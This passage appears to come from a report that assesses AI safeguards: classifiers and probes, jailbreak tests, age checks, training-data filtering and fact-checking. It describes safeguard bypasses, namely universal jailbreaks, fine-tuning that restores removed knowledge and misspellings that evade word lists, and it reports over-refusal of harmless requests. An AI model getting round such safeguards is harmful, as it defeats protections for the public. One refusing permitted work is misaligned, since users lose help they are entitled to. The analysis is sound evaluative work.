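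They then reduced the compute needed by checking in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more. Since a flag only leads to a second check, the first classifier can have a low threshold and raise many false alarms. In the first two-stage system, the first classifier was a language model about a third the size of the second. It passed on roughly 10% of traffic and used 77% of the total compute, because it had to read everything.

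The final system replaces it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, on a mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which gives nearly equal weight to the probe's score and a separate classifier's score. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone. The impossibility theorem of Ball and colleagues doesn't apply to the probe, because it reads the main model's internal state.

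Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the unguarded model's score.

| System | Computing (older pair = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious breaches in attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
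| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system uses about 40 times less computing than the single exchange classifier and 29 times less than the older pair. If the older pair added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues estimated for a similar design, the final system would add less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model. The added computing would then be a weak argument against monitoring, at least for a company with access to its model's internals.

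Refusals fell by less than the 0.05% and 0.38% figures compared by Cunningham and colleagues would imply. The earlier 0.38% was a rise in refusals per conversation, for a classifier covering chemical weapons, while the new 0.05% is a share of individual queries. Compared with their own rebuilt version of the older pair, refusals fell by about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more queries than the two before it.

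Even so, 0.05% is low. The figure comes from a December 2025 trial that ran the classifiers in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, a service with 10 million queries a day would refuse 5,000 of them. If one query in 10,000 were dangerous, there would be 1,000 dangerous queries a day, so at most a fifth of the refusals could be correct.

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious breach, after 30 hours' work. Nobody found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions. The final system had the lowest breach rate of the four, but one breach is weak evidence. If the final system were no better than the older pair, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 breaches on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight breaches in 993,000 queries, less than half the older pair's rate, which is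 better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps. The comparison is still imperfect because Anthropic changed some of the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between rounds.

An attacker who gets past the monitoring may receive a worse answer. Two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 cut its accuracy on GPQA from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Because the drop varied so much, they expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

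### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic designed these tests, ran them on its own product and decided what to publish. It was more candid in its papers than it had to be, and disclosed in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for the first two-stage system, using automated tools and a good deal of effort.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reached a similar conclusion about the whole industry. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. But finding them is getting harder in some areas. For two leading models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and AISI found that protection varied hugely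 between companies and types of harm. AISI also measured only whether models complied, not whether their answers were accurate or a novice could use them.

The time experts need to break a system may be a poor guide to its future safety if software can search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A good classifier can probably stop most casual attackers and slow skilled ones, but no published test supports a stronger claim.

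A case from June 2026 shows that repairing a filter can increase false alarms. Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, and had it identify weaknesses in software. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. It adds that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considers them "extraordinarily strong". This endorsement is useful, but it reaches the public through Anthropic, which has an interest in the result.

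### What happens when the classifier covers more

Low refusal rates are easiest to achieve when the forbidden subject is narrow. Fable 5 was more capable than earlier models, and Anthropic gave it much broader filters. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, low-risk work that both do, and benign tasks such as debugging. The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups. As a deliberate "safety margin", they also block much of the third and some of the fourth. The rule of setting thresholds by the harm of each type of error supports such a margin when a missed attack could be catastrophic.

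At launch, Anthropic expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many queries, so this isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, but it suggests far more interruptions. When the safeguards trigger, the user usually gets an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal.

Biology was affected most, as Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday health questions. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut diversions to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. People can now ask about their lab results. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers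 can't use Fable 5 for much of their work. Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic expects its safeguards to trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

The filters also affected outside measurements of the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, but only 56% when the safeguards interfered. Both figures are fair, but the lower one describes what a member of the public could use.

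Anthropic at first hid from users a Fable 5 safeguard that restricted help with developing advanced language models. After complaints, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible, telling Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The software blogger Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. Effectiveness and user rights conflict here, and Anthropic was right to tell users about the safeguard, because a user who doesn't know that a filter has acted may take a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best.

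Monitoring also affects users in ways that the computing figures leave out. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those its biology classifier stops, to make organised attacks more expensive. It justifies this by the low false-positive rates in those categories, but users still pay if it blocks a harmless question there. VKTR reports that the company also keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly powerful models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over several requests and partly to reduce false positives. Better monitoring may therefore require storing more private conversations.

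### Dialects and languages

Cunningham and colleagues give one refusal rate for users of all languages, which can hide a much higher rate for speakers of one language. If those speakers sent 1% of the queries and the filter refused 2% of theirs, 40 times the average, their refusals would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate.

There are good reasons to suspect such differences. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested automated systems on hate speech that avoids obvious slurs, and on harmless sentences chosen as a contrast. In every language, every system wrongly flagged at least 20% of the harmless sentences or missed at least 20% of the hateful ones. Depending on the language, one classifier wrongly flagged 39% to 62% of the harmless sentences and missed 19% to 54% of the hateful ones. Three of the systems were guard models, which check requests to chatbots,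 so the test was outside their usual task. The figures are not error rates for chatbot monitoring.

The explanation applies more widely than the numbers do. A classifier may give higher scores in one language than in another to sentences that are equally harmful. If the threshold is the same for every language, the classifier then blocks more harmless sentences from speakers of the first language and lets more harmful ones reach speakers of the second. The company could even out these errors by setting a separate threshold for each language, if it had enough labelled examples.

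A filter that treats a dialect worse than standard English may be biased against that way of speaking or just bad at unfamiliar spelling. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of filters on image generators, includes a sensible control for this. It adds random typos to prompts in standard American English until they differ from the originals as much as the dialect versions do, by a numerical measure of similarity. If the filter treats the dialect versions worse than the ones with typos, unfamiliar spelling alone can't be the reason.

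Tests of whole chatbots are more reassuring. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) gave seven models 500 harmful prompts in Arabic dialects, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 0.2% to 4.6%. The judgments of the language model that graded the answers differed from a human's on 22% of a sample, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The test also didn't count refusals of harmless prompts, so a chatbot that refused every question in Egyptian Arabic would have had a perfect score. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that protection was only slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

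### Harms outside the rules

A classifier is trained to flag only what its rules describe. Sharma and colleagues, for example, didn't train their chemical-weapons classifiers to flag someone planning a bank robbery.

General safety classifiers cover far more topics. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open model trained by a similar method on 46 sets of rules, 29 of them for harmful content. The model checks only prompts, so it is strictly a form of input restriction. Across seven public test sets, its smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The false-positive rate is far above Anthropic's 0.05% of traffic, but test sets contain many more borderline prompts than ordinary use does. The model's developers reviewed the apparent misses and concluded that most were harmless prompts the test sets had mislabelled. They had an interest in that conclusion,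 but people do disagree about what counts as harm when the subject is broader than nerve gas.

These classifiers miss most false statements. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of how language models spread falsehoods in different languages, tested ShieldGemma-27B, a widely used safety classifier, which flagged 6% of cases in English, 4% in Arabic and French, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. The best version of Llama Guard, a rival classifier, did significantly better.

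## Tests of restricting prompts, users and training data

The simplest input restriction is a list of forbidden words. Software compares each prompt with the list and refuses any that match.

### Refusing words and topics

Checking a prompt against a list of blocked words takes almost no computation, but a word is poor evidence of what someone wants. A list containing "home address" would block a bank customer who asks how to change their home address, but would allow "Which street does she live on?" Adding "street" and "live" would block that question along with many harmless ones about street parking and live music. Attackers can also misspell a blocked word or switch languages, and the company can't list every variant.

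*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how blunt such a list is, though on training documents rather than prompts. A language model drew up the list from about 24,500 documents on biology related to weapons, and software flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. In the last phase of training, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents. When a classifier checked the flagged documents and made the final decision, the share fell to 4.96%, which means it cleared almost half of them. Some of those decisions may have been wrong, but a list that produces this many doubtful matches shouldn't be used alone to decide what to remove. It works better as a first check, because it let more than 90% of documents through without using the classifier.

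Safety training can also make models refuse harmless prompts, even without a list. Röttger and colleagues built the XSTest collection in 2023 to measure this. One of its 250 safe prompts asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, contains 80,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't. Among models of that time, those that refused more of the truly harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9.

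Newer models do much better on XSTest. The unfiltered model in the Jev test refused only 1.2% of the safe prompts, although it refused more of them when the filter was added. A low refusal rate is weaker evidence now than in 2023, because the prompts are public and developers may have trained on them.

A topic block makes a chatbot refuse all questions on a subject, whatever their wording or purpose. Unlike most input restrictions, it can prevent false outputs, because a chatbot that won't discuss elections can't say anything false about them. Google took this approach with its Gemini chatbot. In December 2023 it said it would limit answers to election questions, and in March 2024, shortly before India's general election, it said the restrictions had begun. People who asked about candidates or parties got a short refusal and a suggestion to try Google Search.

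The non-profit AI Forensics tested chatbots' limits on election prompts in 2024. Gemini's website blocked 98% of the group's election prompts, while Microsoft's Copilot blocked about half. On the European elections, Copilot blocked 90% of prompts in English but only 28% in German. AI Forensics found no such block when it used Gemini through the interface developers use to build their own products, so voters could still get Gemini's answers through other developers' apps.

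The block also stopped Gemini from answering questions that had little to do with voting. In March 2025, four months after the US election, TechCrunch found that Gemini sometimes refused to name the sitting president and vice president. It is unclear how much of the block remains in late 2026. Being sent to a search engine is a modest loss for someone asking about polling dates, but a larger one for someone who wants two parties' tax plans explained in simple language, a task chatbots do well.

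OpenAI introduced a narrower block on October 30, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, even where the detail is easy to find online. It won't reconstruct an attack, including which weapons the attacker used and how they got them, and it will avoid comparing in detail how much harm different attacks caused. People can still ask how an attack affected a community, or how to spot warning signs.

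OpenAI says these limits apply regardless of a user's reason for asking, which is a change of approach. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) noted that people talk about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways, and said that the company trained ChatGPT to recognise the difference. ChatGPT doesn't have to make that distinction under the new limits, which makes them harder to talk one's way around. But they also deny answers to historians, crime reporters and anyone arguing about gun law, whose main question is often how an attacker got a weapon. The gain is uncertain because the limits cover material that a determined person can read elsewhere. The strongest argument for them is that they stop a chatbot from assembling scattered details into a plan or feeding a fixation.

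Anthropic went further on December 8, when it said it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). The announcement followed reports that the US National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research. The block also stops cryptographers who look for weaknesses in order to repair them.

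Companies also have reasons to refuse less. OpenAI executives told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Hundreds of users had reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and some received step-by-step guides. The executives' worry was still reasonable. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, so a thousand would-be poisoners would be one user in a million, and blocking the whole subject would turn away far more students, nurses and researchers than criminals. The guides are a reason to use better classifiers, such as those that read the prompt and the answer together, rather than to block more of the topic.

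### Restricting users by age and identity

A company can also vary its answers by user. To do this by age, companies usually either ask users for proof or estimate their age. OpenAI starts with an estimate. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* lists the signals OpenAI's prediction model uses, which are the age of the account, the hours when it is active, usage patterns, conversation topics and the user's stated age. ChatGPT then applies teen settings to accounts estimated to belong to people aged 13 to 17.

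OpenAI says in Better Internet for Kids' *About our SID activities* that when it isn't confident about someone's age, it will default to the under-18 version and give adults ways to verify their age. This low threshold for treating users as minors should put many adults in the under-18 version and miss few minors.

The Institute reported the opposite problem in October 2026. Its testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to teen mode, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. This is hard to reconcile with a policy of treating users as minors when their age is in doubt. Teenagers who lie about their date of birth when signing up may never face the teen limits, which would then mainly restrict those who told the truth. OpenAI said on October 30 that it had since strengthened the system, which now keeps checking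 for new signals.

The Institute's test shows a serious gap but doesn't give an error rate. Measuring one would require a large sample of ordinary users whose ages are known. Adults posing as children may also behave differently from real children. For example, they probably don't ask for help with algebra homework after school.

Even a fairly accurate system would misplace many people. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that 10% of a service's billion users are under 18, and that the system recognises 90% of these minors but wrongly places 5% of adults in teen mode. Teen mode would then contain 90 million minors and 45 million adults, so two-thirds of the people in it would belong there. Another 10 million minors would have the adult version.

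The October announcement made wrong guesses about a user's age more consequential. ChatGPT will stop giving users it classifies as minors practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless and nothing in the account suggests violent intent. A 17-year-old who hunts with a parent, or who wants to know how burglar alarms work before applying for an apprenticeship, may lose a useful answer, as may an adult mistaken for a teenager.

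These losses matter because most teenagers use chatbots for ordinary purposes. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teens on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a single week. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a high figure, but this one is plausible. The new limit is easier to defend than a ban on teenage users, which would deprive them of all these uses.

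An adult in teen mode can confirm their age through Persona, a verification company that OpenAI uses. Such checks typically involve a selfie or an identity document, so the adult has to give up some privacy to get their previous service back. OpenAI describes teen safety and privacy as being in tension. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* calls that view "not entirely wrong" but points out that others have used child safety to weaken privacy protections. Age prediction eases the tension because most adults never show a document, but it also adds to it because the company has to analyse everyone's habits and conversations to decide whom to ask.

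Placing users correctly also doesn't guarantee that they are protected. The Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, using the same kinds of account. After the launch, ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it failed to direct users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the mental health conversations that warranted it. The Institute also found that some protections had become worse, and it rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s. (The Institute gets some of its funding from industry, including makers of products it tests, but says it controls its own results.) The tests predate the October limits, so they don't cover the new weapons rule.

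Under verified access, everyone starts with a restricted service, and the company lifts restrictions for people who prove who they are or what they do. This suits subjects where an attacker and a defender might send the same request, because the company can consider who is asking when it can't judge intent from the prompt. For example, a hospital's security team can use a capable model to test its own network, while unverified users can't use the model for that kind of work. The company has to vet applicants, though, and vetting tends to favour people at large institutions over independent researchers, students and small firms.

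Martin reports that Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models partly to monitor and block potentially dangerous requests. In June 2026 the US government added a much cruder test, ordering Anthropic under export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. Nationality is a poor indicator of whether someone is a criminal. The order cut off a security engineer at a Dutch hospital but not an American fraudster.

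Restricting users can delay misuse, but only until someone publishes a similar model without restrictions. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, appeared in October 2026 and performed about as well as Mythos 5, from June. A delay of a few months is useful if defenders spend it repairing software, but it does little for those who were refused access to the tool that finds the flaws.

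### Removing knowledge from the training data

Once someone downloads a model, its developer can no longer monitor prompts, check ages or close accounts, and the person who downloaded it can train it to stop refusing requests. The remaining option is to release a model that never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of this approach.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model. For the others, they first removed documents that might teach "biothreat proxy knowledge", such as how certain viruses spread between mammals. These facts are fairly harmless but stand in for ones that would help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter removed every document that a keyword list caught, 8.42% of the main training text.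 A milder filter used a classifier as a second check in the last phase of training.

They then tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on these subjects. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

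A harder test was whether an attacker could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen material. Fine-tuning usually undoes existing safeguards within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 300 million tokens of the forbidden kind of text. The filtered models resisted relearning the knowledge for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training.

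Researchers compared filtering with circuit-breaking, a defence that trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal processing. The two methods have different weaknesses.

| What the attacker or user does | Filtered training data | Circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions directly | Low scores | Low scores |
| Fine-tunes on biothreat text | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
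| Fine-tunes on unrelated text | No change | Quickly stops working |
| Supplies a passage containing the answer | Fails | Resists |
| Fine-tunes and supplies a passage | Fails | Fails |

The third row matters for ordinary customers, because firms often fine-tune models on their own documents and could remove a safeguard by accident. The fourth row is a bigger problem, because a filtered model can still use a paper on the forbidden subject if a search tool retrieves it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with such a search tool could read the paper without the model's help. That is true of a single fact, but less so of a long technical paper that a novice would need explained. Combining the two defences helped against several attacks but did not stop the one in the last row.

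Ten thousand steps is also not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They expect good material to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That wouldn't be much of an obstacle for an attacker with a government's resources, but it probably would be for a lone amateur.

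Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and took about a day and a half on 80 chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the method expensive, which seems too pessimistic, at least for one well-defined subject. Deciding what to remove is harder. O'Brien and colleagues could rely on an existing set of expert-labelled documents, but a developer that also wanted to cover chemistry, explosives and surveillance would need something similar for each. Correcting a mistake may also require training the model again.

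Biologists are the most likely to lose legitimate answers, because someone developing a vaccine needs much of the same virology as someone making a weapon. The claim that filtering training data did no measurable harm applies to subjects outside biology. The loss may also be hard to notice, because a model that lacks the knowledge may guess, whereas a prompt filter gives the biologist a refusal they can appeal. If the model does guess, removing harmful outputs would add false ones.

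O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could train it without the dangerous material, then connect it to a database of that material only for trusted users. The filtered model's ability to learn from a supplied passage would then be an advantage. This combination of data filtering and verified access seems the best way to protect both the public and the virologist, provided that the company vets people fairly.

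The experiments were limited to small models that had no training as chatbots and answered only test questions. Filtering may not work against other kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained with it. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can learn from almost anywhere in its training data.

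Hacking fits neither description well, because it depends both on specific facts about software flaws and on programming skill, which developers want their models to have. Kimi K3.1 Pro provides a rare test at full scale. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising as the later training went on. Moonshot traced the rise to security material mixed into the general training data and to security exercises in the trial-and-error stage that followed. Before release, the company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

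Moonshot then measured the difference on its own test. The model receives a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to run code of its choice by exploiting a recently disclosed flaw. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

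Filtering security content out of the training data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without the filtering, the new training had raised the score by 57 points over K3, and the released model kept 48 of those points, about five-sixths of the improvement. Some security content may have passed through Moonshot's filter, but more likely, a model trained heavily on finding and fixing ordinary bugs learns most of what it needs to exploit them.

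Two other differences from *Deep Ignorance* probably contributed. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text from the start, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and made its cuts in later stages, after the base model had presumably been trained on a good deal of text about security. Moonshot's test also gives the model the source code and a hint, which resembles the condition in which the filtered biology models also failed. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it suggests that a developer could remove much more of the hacking ability only by starting earlier or by accepting a model that is worse at programming, which few companies would do.

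The Moonshot figures come from the company's own test, but the AI Security Institute has since tested the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on simulated company networks. The model completed the full attack on a small network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5, and completed a harder version once. Both models failed on the most difficult network. According to Martin, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. No one was defending the networks, so the results don't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

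Moonshot says it made the cuts so that its release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. But by Moonshot's own measurement, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, so an attacker could get some of the removed ability by downloading that model instead.

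## Tests of automatic fact-checking

Software can catch false advice, such as telling people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, only if it can judge whether the advice is true. Automatic fact-checkers do this by comparing claims with evidence. People often confuse them with two other tools that don't check claims this way.

### Fake-news classifiers and detectors of machine-written text

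Fake-news classifiers rely on an article's wording, its source or the way it spreads. *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs* (Chen and Shu, 2023) surveys the clues they use. Misleading tweets tend to be longer and more negative than accurate ones and to use a smaller vocabulary. Misleading articles contain more swear words and superlatives. Other classifiers use data on who shares a story and how people react to it.

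These clues help little with chatbot answers. A chatbot gives bad dietary advice in the same calm tone as good advice, and nobody shares or comments on a private conversation. Chen and Shu cite research showing that false text from language models was harder for both people and software to detect than human-written text with the same meaning. Fake-news classifiers also perform worse on new topics and later periods, because the stories they were trained on go out of date.

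A detector of machine-written text estimates whether a person or a language model wrote something, not whether it is true. Every chatbot answer is machine-written, so a perfect detector would flag all of them, including the correct ones. Schools and conferences use these detectors to discourage people from submitting a chatbot's work, and they can backfire even for that purpose.

Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, show this with a mathematical model of an author who decides how much of a text to leave to a chatbot. The detector penalises one feature, such as clichés, but the quality of the text also depends on others, such as the strength of its argument. Suppose a text written by the author alone would gain 5 points for its argument and lose 1 for its clichés, for a quality of 4. One written by the chatbot alone would gain 10 and lose 4, for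 a quality of 6, so without a detector the author leaves everything to the chatbot.

Suppose a school heavily penalises any text whose clichés lower its quality by more than 2, and the author can't disguise them. The author will give the chatbot only a third of the work. If the result is a blend in the same proportion, its argument is worth about 6.7 and its clichés subtract 2, for a quality of about 4.7. The detector reduced the clichés, which were a real fault, but the text is worse than before.

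Detection can also lead some authors to use chatbots more. An author whose own style sets off the detector has to edit out the clichés anyway, and may then decide to let the chatbot write the argument too. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this can happen however severe the penalty is. They also prove that other authors produce better work under detection, and their model doesn't establish how often the harmful effect occurs. Their model assumes that authors know exactly what will trigger the detector, which few do.

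### Checking an answer claim by claim

Fact-checking software usually finds the claims, retrieves evidence and then predicts a verdict (*ElementCheck*, 2026). Suppose a chatbot drafts this reply to the patient from earlier: "The pancreas makes enzymes that break down fat. People with pancreatic cancer should therefore avoid high-fat foods. Doctors can prescribe them as capsules."

The software first splits the draft into three claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. It has to replace "them" in the last sentence with "pancreatic enzymes", or it will search for high-fat foods in capsules. It then searches for evidence on each claim in a medical database or on the web.

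Next, a language model compares each claim with the search results. Many systems use the three verdicts of FEVER, a public test built on Wikipedia. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) lists them as "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info". Here the claims about enzymes should be marked as supported and the one about fat as refuted.

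The company then has to decide what to do about the refuted claim. It can have the model correct the sentence, then check the correction in case that is wrong too. It can instead keep the sentence and label it, or withhold the sentence or the whole answer. Correction helps the patient most when the evidence is good. If the verdict is "not enough info", the company lacks the evidence to correct the claim and can only label or withhold it.

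Each step can fail. Splitting may drop a qualification, so that advice for some patients becomes advice for all. The search may find a blog that repeats the myth. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a working paper by the researcher Morgan Wack, which found that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. The comparison can also go wrong. When the British charity Full Fact asked chatbots about a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT misidentified it as footage of a residential fire in Tel Aviv, and named an Israeli outlet and a date.

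Claims with citations therefore still need to be checked. NPR also reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis examined Google's AI summaries and found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims. Only a small fraction of these unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked a citation. Google replied that its summaries sometimes draw on several pages.

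The search step also raises a privacy problem, because a company that uses an outside search engine or fact-checking service sends that service part of the conversation. A search about enzyme capsules reveals little, but one that names the user's employer or describes a rare illness could identify someone.

### Accuracy and cost of claim-by-claim checks

The best-known laboratory test of this procedure is Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluation of SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE uses a language model to split a long answer into single facts, run Google searches on each and check whether the results support it. DeepMind compared SAFE's verdicts with those of paid human raters on about 16,000 facts from 496 answers, and the verdicts matched on 72% of the facts. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE right in 76.

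People often cite that second figure as proof that SAFE outperforms human raters, and it probably did outperform the raters in this test. But if SAFE was wrong in about a quarter of the disagreements, it was wrong on nearly 7% of all the facts, plus any on which it and the raters made the same mistake. The answers averaged 32 facts each, so SAFE gave at least two wrong verdicts per answer on average. That error rate is tolerable for ranking models, which was SAFE's purpose, but a company that withheld every answer in which SAFE rated a fact as unsupported would withhold many good ones.

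SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human raters. At that rate, a chatbot that gives 10 million answers a day would need $1.9 million a day for checking. Language models have become cheaper to run since then, and a company with its own search engine would pay less for searches, but checking every claim in every answer is still a large expense. A company could avoid most of that expense by checking only answers about medicine, law and other subjects where errors do the most damage.

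Researchers have since tried breaking claims into still smaller parts, such as a name or a date. *ElementCheck* notes that this improves the verdicts but takes more computing and time, and the number of parts grows quickly in a long answer. Delay is a particular problem in chat, where people are used to seeing the first words almost immediately. The software can check many claims at once, but it can't release the answer until the slowest check finishes.

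### Measuring disagreement between answers

A cheaper check needs no outside evidence and compares the model's answers to the same question, asked several times. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact, but will often differ if it is guessing.

Comparing the words alone would be misleading, because "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" differ in wording but agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by sorting the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The software then calculates the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread across the groups. In its simplest form it is

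semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all the groups. If all ten answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is 0.33, and if they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, the entropy was ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three answers.

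Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and math word problems, using ten answers per question and six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. For a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and the rival methods they tried scored about 69%. These are averages for models that are now very old, and one of the rivals, which asks the model how likely its answer is to be true, improved as models got larger.

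Some of the mistakes came from how the software grouped the answers. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Both were right, but the software put them in different groups and treated the model as uncertain.

A more serious weakness is that semantic entropy misses any error the model makes every time. If a model has learned the myth that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fat, it may repeat it in ten answers out of ten. The entropy is then 0, the same as when the model correctly names the capital of France. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. Popular myths can cause such errors because they are common in training data, and readers are likely to believe them.

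Searching for evidence and measuring disagreement among answers therefore complement each other. A search can refute a myth if good sources exist, while disagreement can expose a guess about an obscure person with no record on the web. Both can fail when a chatbot searches the web before answering, because a single false page may shape all ten answers and then also turn up as the evidence.

Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computing as generating one. *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes a probe that uses less computing because it estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal state during a single run. Like the probes in Anthropic's monitoring, it requires access to the model's internals.

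### When a check withholds the answer

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent figures on how many good answers a company loses by withholding doubtful ones. The researchers gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined to answer.

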